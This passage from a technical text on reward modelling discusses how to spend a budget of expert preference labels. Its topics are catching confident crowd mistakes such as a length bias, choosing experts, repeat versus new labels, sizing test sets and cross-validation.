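Close votes are a reasonable place to start, because an expert who judges pairs with 3-to-2 votes will correct the crowd 35% of the time, compared with 21% for random pairs. But these pairs contain only about half of the crowd's mistakes. On misleading items, 63% of the wrong verdicts come from votes of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. If the workers were right only 10% of the time on those items, all five would agree on the wrong response in 59% of cases.

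### Looking for confident mistakes

To find such errors, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the crowd or a model trained on its labels. One place to start is a list of likely spurious features, such as length. In the two-feature model, an expert label corrects a preference for length only if the pair separates length from quality. The developer can look for pairs in which the crowd strongly preferred a much longer response but an AI judge told to check the facts found an error in it. The developer can also search for pairs similar to the reward model's known failures, as the Skywork team did.

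The expert set should also include pairs in which the longer response really is better, or the reward model may learn to prefer shorter responses.

Some errors will not be on anyone's list, and a random sample is the only fair chance of finding them. If an error affects a share f of all pairs, the chance that it appears at least once among n random pairs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an error affects 2% of pairs, a random sample of 150 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example, and costs $4,800. On average the error will appear three times, which may be enough for someone to notice the pattern if the experts write down their reasons. Xu and colleagues included a smaller check of this kind, in which people judged fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs, taken from those on which the reward model and GPT-4o agreed most strongly. This would expose a badly misunderstood task, but probably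 not a bias that affects 2% of pairs.

### Which expert to ask

If crowd errors were independent, experts would rarely be worth their price. Eleven workers' votes cost about $14 and would reach the 92% accuracy calculated earlier, while one lawyer's judgment costs $32 and will sometimes be wrong. The main reason to pay an expert is therefore to correct errors that crowd workers share.

An expert's knowledge is also limited to a field. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added this to the usual model of preferences:

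P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

The number β measures how reliable a rater is, from 0 for one who guesses to very high values for one who almost always picks the better option. In one study, β depended on both the rater and the question. The researchers simulated four specialists, each reliable in one area, and used their judgments to train simulated machines to walk and to balance a pole. Sending each question to the best-suited specialist instead of a random one raised the final score from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing. The balancing scores varied so much over five runs that only the gain for walking is convincing.

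The algorithm had exact figures for how reliable each specialist was on each question. A developer has only experts' degrees, job titles and perhaps some test results, so the gain from matching real experts to questions will be smaller. Some comparisons also fell outside every specialist's area. For example, whether an employer may demand a medical test is partly a legal and partly a medical question, so it may be better to ask a lawyer and a doctor about their own parts than to ask either for an overall verdict.

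Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, considered raters who differ in price as well as reliability. At each step, their algorithm decides whether to act on what it knows or pay for an answer, and whom to ask. In one simulation, it recommended conferences to a student and could ask any of three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. It learned the student's needs more accurately when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random. But one professor guessed at random and another did barely better, so the choice mattered far more than it would among experts a developer had already screened.

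In another simulation, the algorithm could choose between a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 rapid COVID-19 test and a $62 laboratory test. It found the best vaccine with few tests, while methods that did all their testing in a fixed first phase spent too much. The algorithm tracks every possible set of values, which is feasible with three kinds of paper but not with a neural network that scores text. The principle of buying information only while it could change a decision still applies.

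The researchers also showed how to estimate reliability. If a rater picks the worse of two options with probability P, then β is proportional to log((1 − P)/P). Snow and colleagues used the same quantity to weight crowd workers' votes. A developer could estimate it by giving every candidate the same screening questions with known answers.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) instead describes a method that estimates raters' reliability during training and requests feedback only on actions whose value is uncertain. With simulated raters, the method sped up learning in most tests, including computer games and blood sugar control. Like other methods that judge raters by comparing them with each other, it could rate people as reliable because they make the same error.

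### When a less reliable rater tells you more

The most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A perfect rater always prefers the better response, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the size of the difference can't be learned from their answers. A less reliable rater makes more mistakes when the scores are close. With β = 1, such a rater picks the better response 62% of the time when the scores differ by 0.5 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so the difference can be estimated from repeated answers.

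This favors crowds over experts only under the formula's assumption that raters are never wrong more than half the time. A bias that most workers share violates that assumption. An easier way to learn the size of a difference is to ask the experts how strong each preference is, as the HelpSteer2 project asked its annotators.

### Repeat labels or new pairs

With 300 expert labels, a developer can have three experts judge each of 100 pairs or one expert judge each of 300. No published experiment appears to have compared these options for reward models with real experts, but some arithmetic can help a developer choose.

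With the 80% accuracy and independent errors assumed earlier, the first option gives about 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and the second gives 240 correct and 60 wrong. The two sets are about equally informative about a lesson that all the pairs share, such as how much length should count, because random errors partly cancel out across pairs. The 300 pairs also cover three times as many situations. New pairs are therefore usually the better use of the budget for training, and they have a further advantage when experts are less than 80% accurate.

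When a developer singles out the pairs on which experts contradict the crowd, it helps to get more than one expert opinion on those pairs. Suppose the crowd is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs. A single expert who is right 80% of the time will contradict the crowd on 80 of the 100 pairs it got wrong, but also on 180 of the 900 it got right. More than two thirds of the contradictions are then the expert's own mistakes. Getting a second and third opinion on only the contradicted pairs removes most of these mistakes.

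| Pairs the developer keeps | Crowd really wrong | Expert mistakes | Expert labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert contradicts the crowd | 80 | 180 | 1,000 |
| A second expert agrees with the first | 64 | 36 | 1,260 |
| A third expert agrees too | 51 | 7 | 1,360 |

Three opinions on every pair would take 3,000 labels. Checking only the contradictions takes fewer than half as many, but it misses 49 of the crowd's 100 errors, probably including many of the hardest. Extra opinions also can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

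In any test of lock-in, if most of the pairs counted as crowd errors are really expert mistakes, a reward model that has kept the crowd's correct judgments will appear to have kept the crowd's errors.

### How many labels to keep for testing

Some of the budget has to go to a separate test set, because expert labels that a model trains on can't fairly measure how good the model is. A developer has to pay for these test labels as well as the labels used to decide when to stop training. In the experiment by Mallen and Belrose, the labels used to decide when to stop counted toward the budget, but the test labels came free with the datasets.

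If a reward model agrees with a share p of n test labels, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that agrees with experts 75% of the time, the margins and costs are as follows.

| Test pairs | Margin of error | Cost at $32 a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | $3,200 |
| 250 | ±5.4 | $8,000 |
| 500 | ±3.8 | $16,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 | $32,000 |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 | $64,000 |

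A hundred pairs can reveal a disaster but not a modest improvement.

Errors in the test labels also make good and bad models look more alike. If the experts are right 80% of the time and their errors are random, a model that is right on 90% of pairs agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A model that is right on 80% agrees with them on 68%, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to six.

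Comparing two models can be much cheaper than measuring the accuracy of either one. When both choose the same response, the expert's verdict doesn't affect the difference between them. The developer can therefore run both models on 2,000 unlabeled pairs and pay experts to label only the pairs on which they differ. If the models differ on 15% of the pairs, this takes 300 labels and costs $9,600 instead of $64,000. If the experts agree with the staged model on 180 of these pairs and with the fresh model on 120, the staged model is ahead by 60 out of 2,000, or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. However, these labels don't show how accurate either model is, and a third model will differ from the first two on other pairs.

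Measuring a particular type of error requires test pairs chosen for it. If the longer response is clearly worse in 10% of cases, a random test of 500 pairs contains only about 50 such pairs, and the margin of error for accuracy on them is about 14 points, too wide to detect most cases of weak lock-in. Deliberately collecting 250 of these pairs reduces the margin to about 6 points. The developer should report this score separately, because averaging it with the score from the random sample would give these pairs far more influence than they have in normal use.

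A test set also stops being a fair measure of accuracy once a developer has used it to choose between many versions of a model. If a developer compares ten equally good versions on 250 pairs, the winner's score will exceed its real accuracy by up to about 4 points through luck. The final check therefore needs pairs that weren't used to choose the winner.

If a developer has only a few hundred expert labels, holding back enough for a precise test would leave too few for training. Cross-validation avoids this problem by using every label for both. The developer divides the labels into five parts and trains five reward models, each on four of the parts, then tests each model on the part left out of its training. This requires only four more training runs than training a single model. The result measures how well the training method works, which is what the developer needs to know when choosing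 between staged training, pooling and weighting. It doesn't measure how good any one finished model is.
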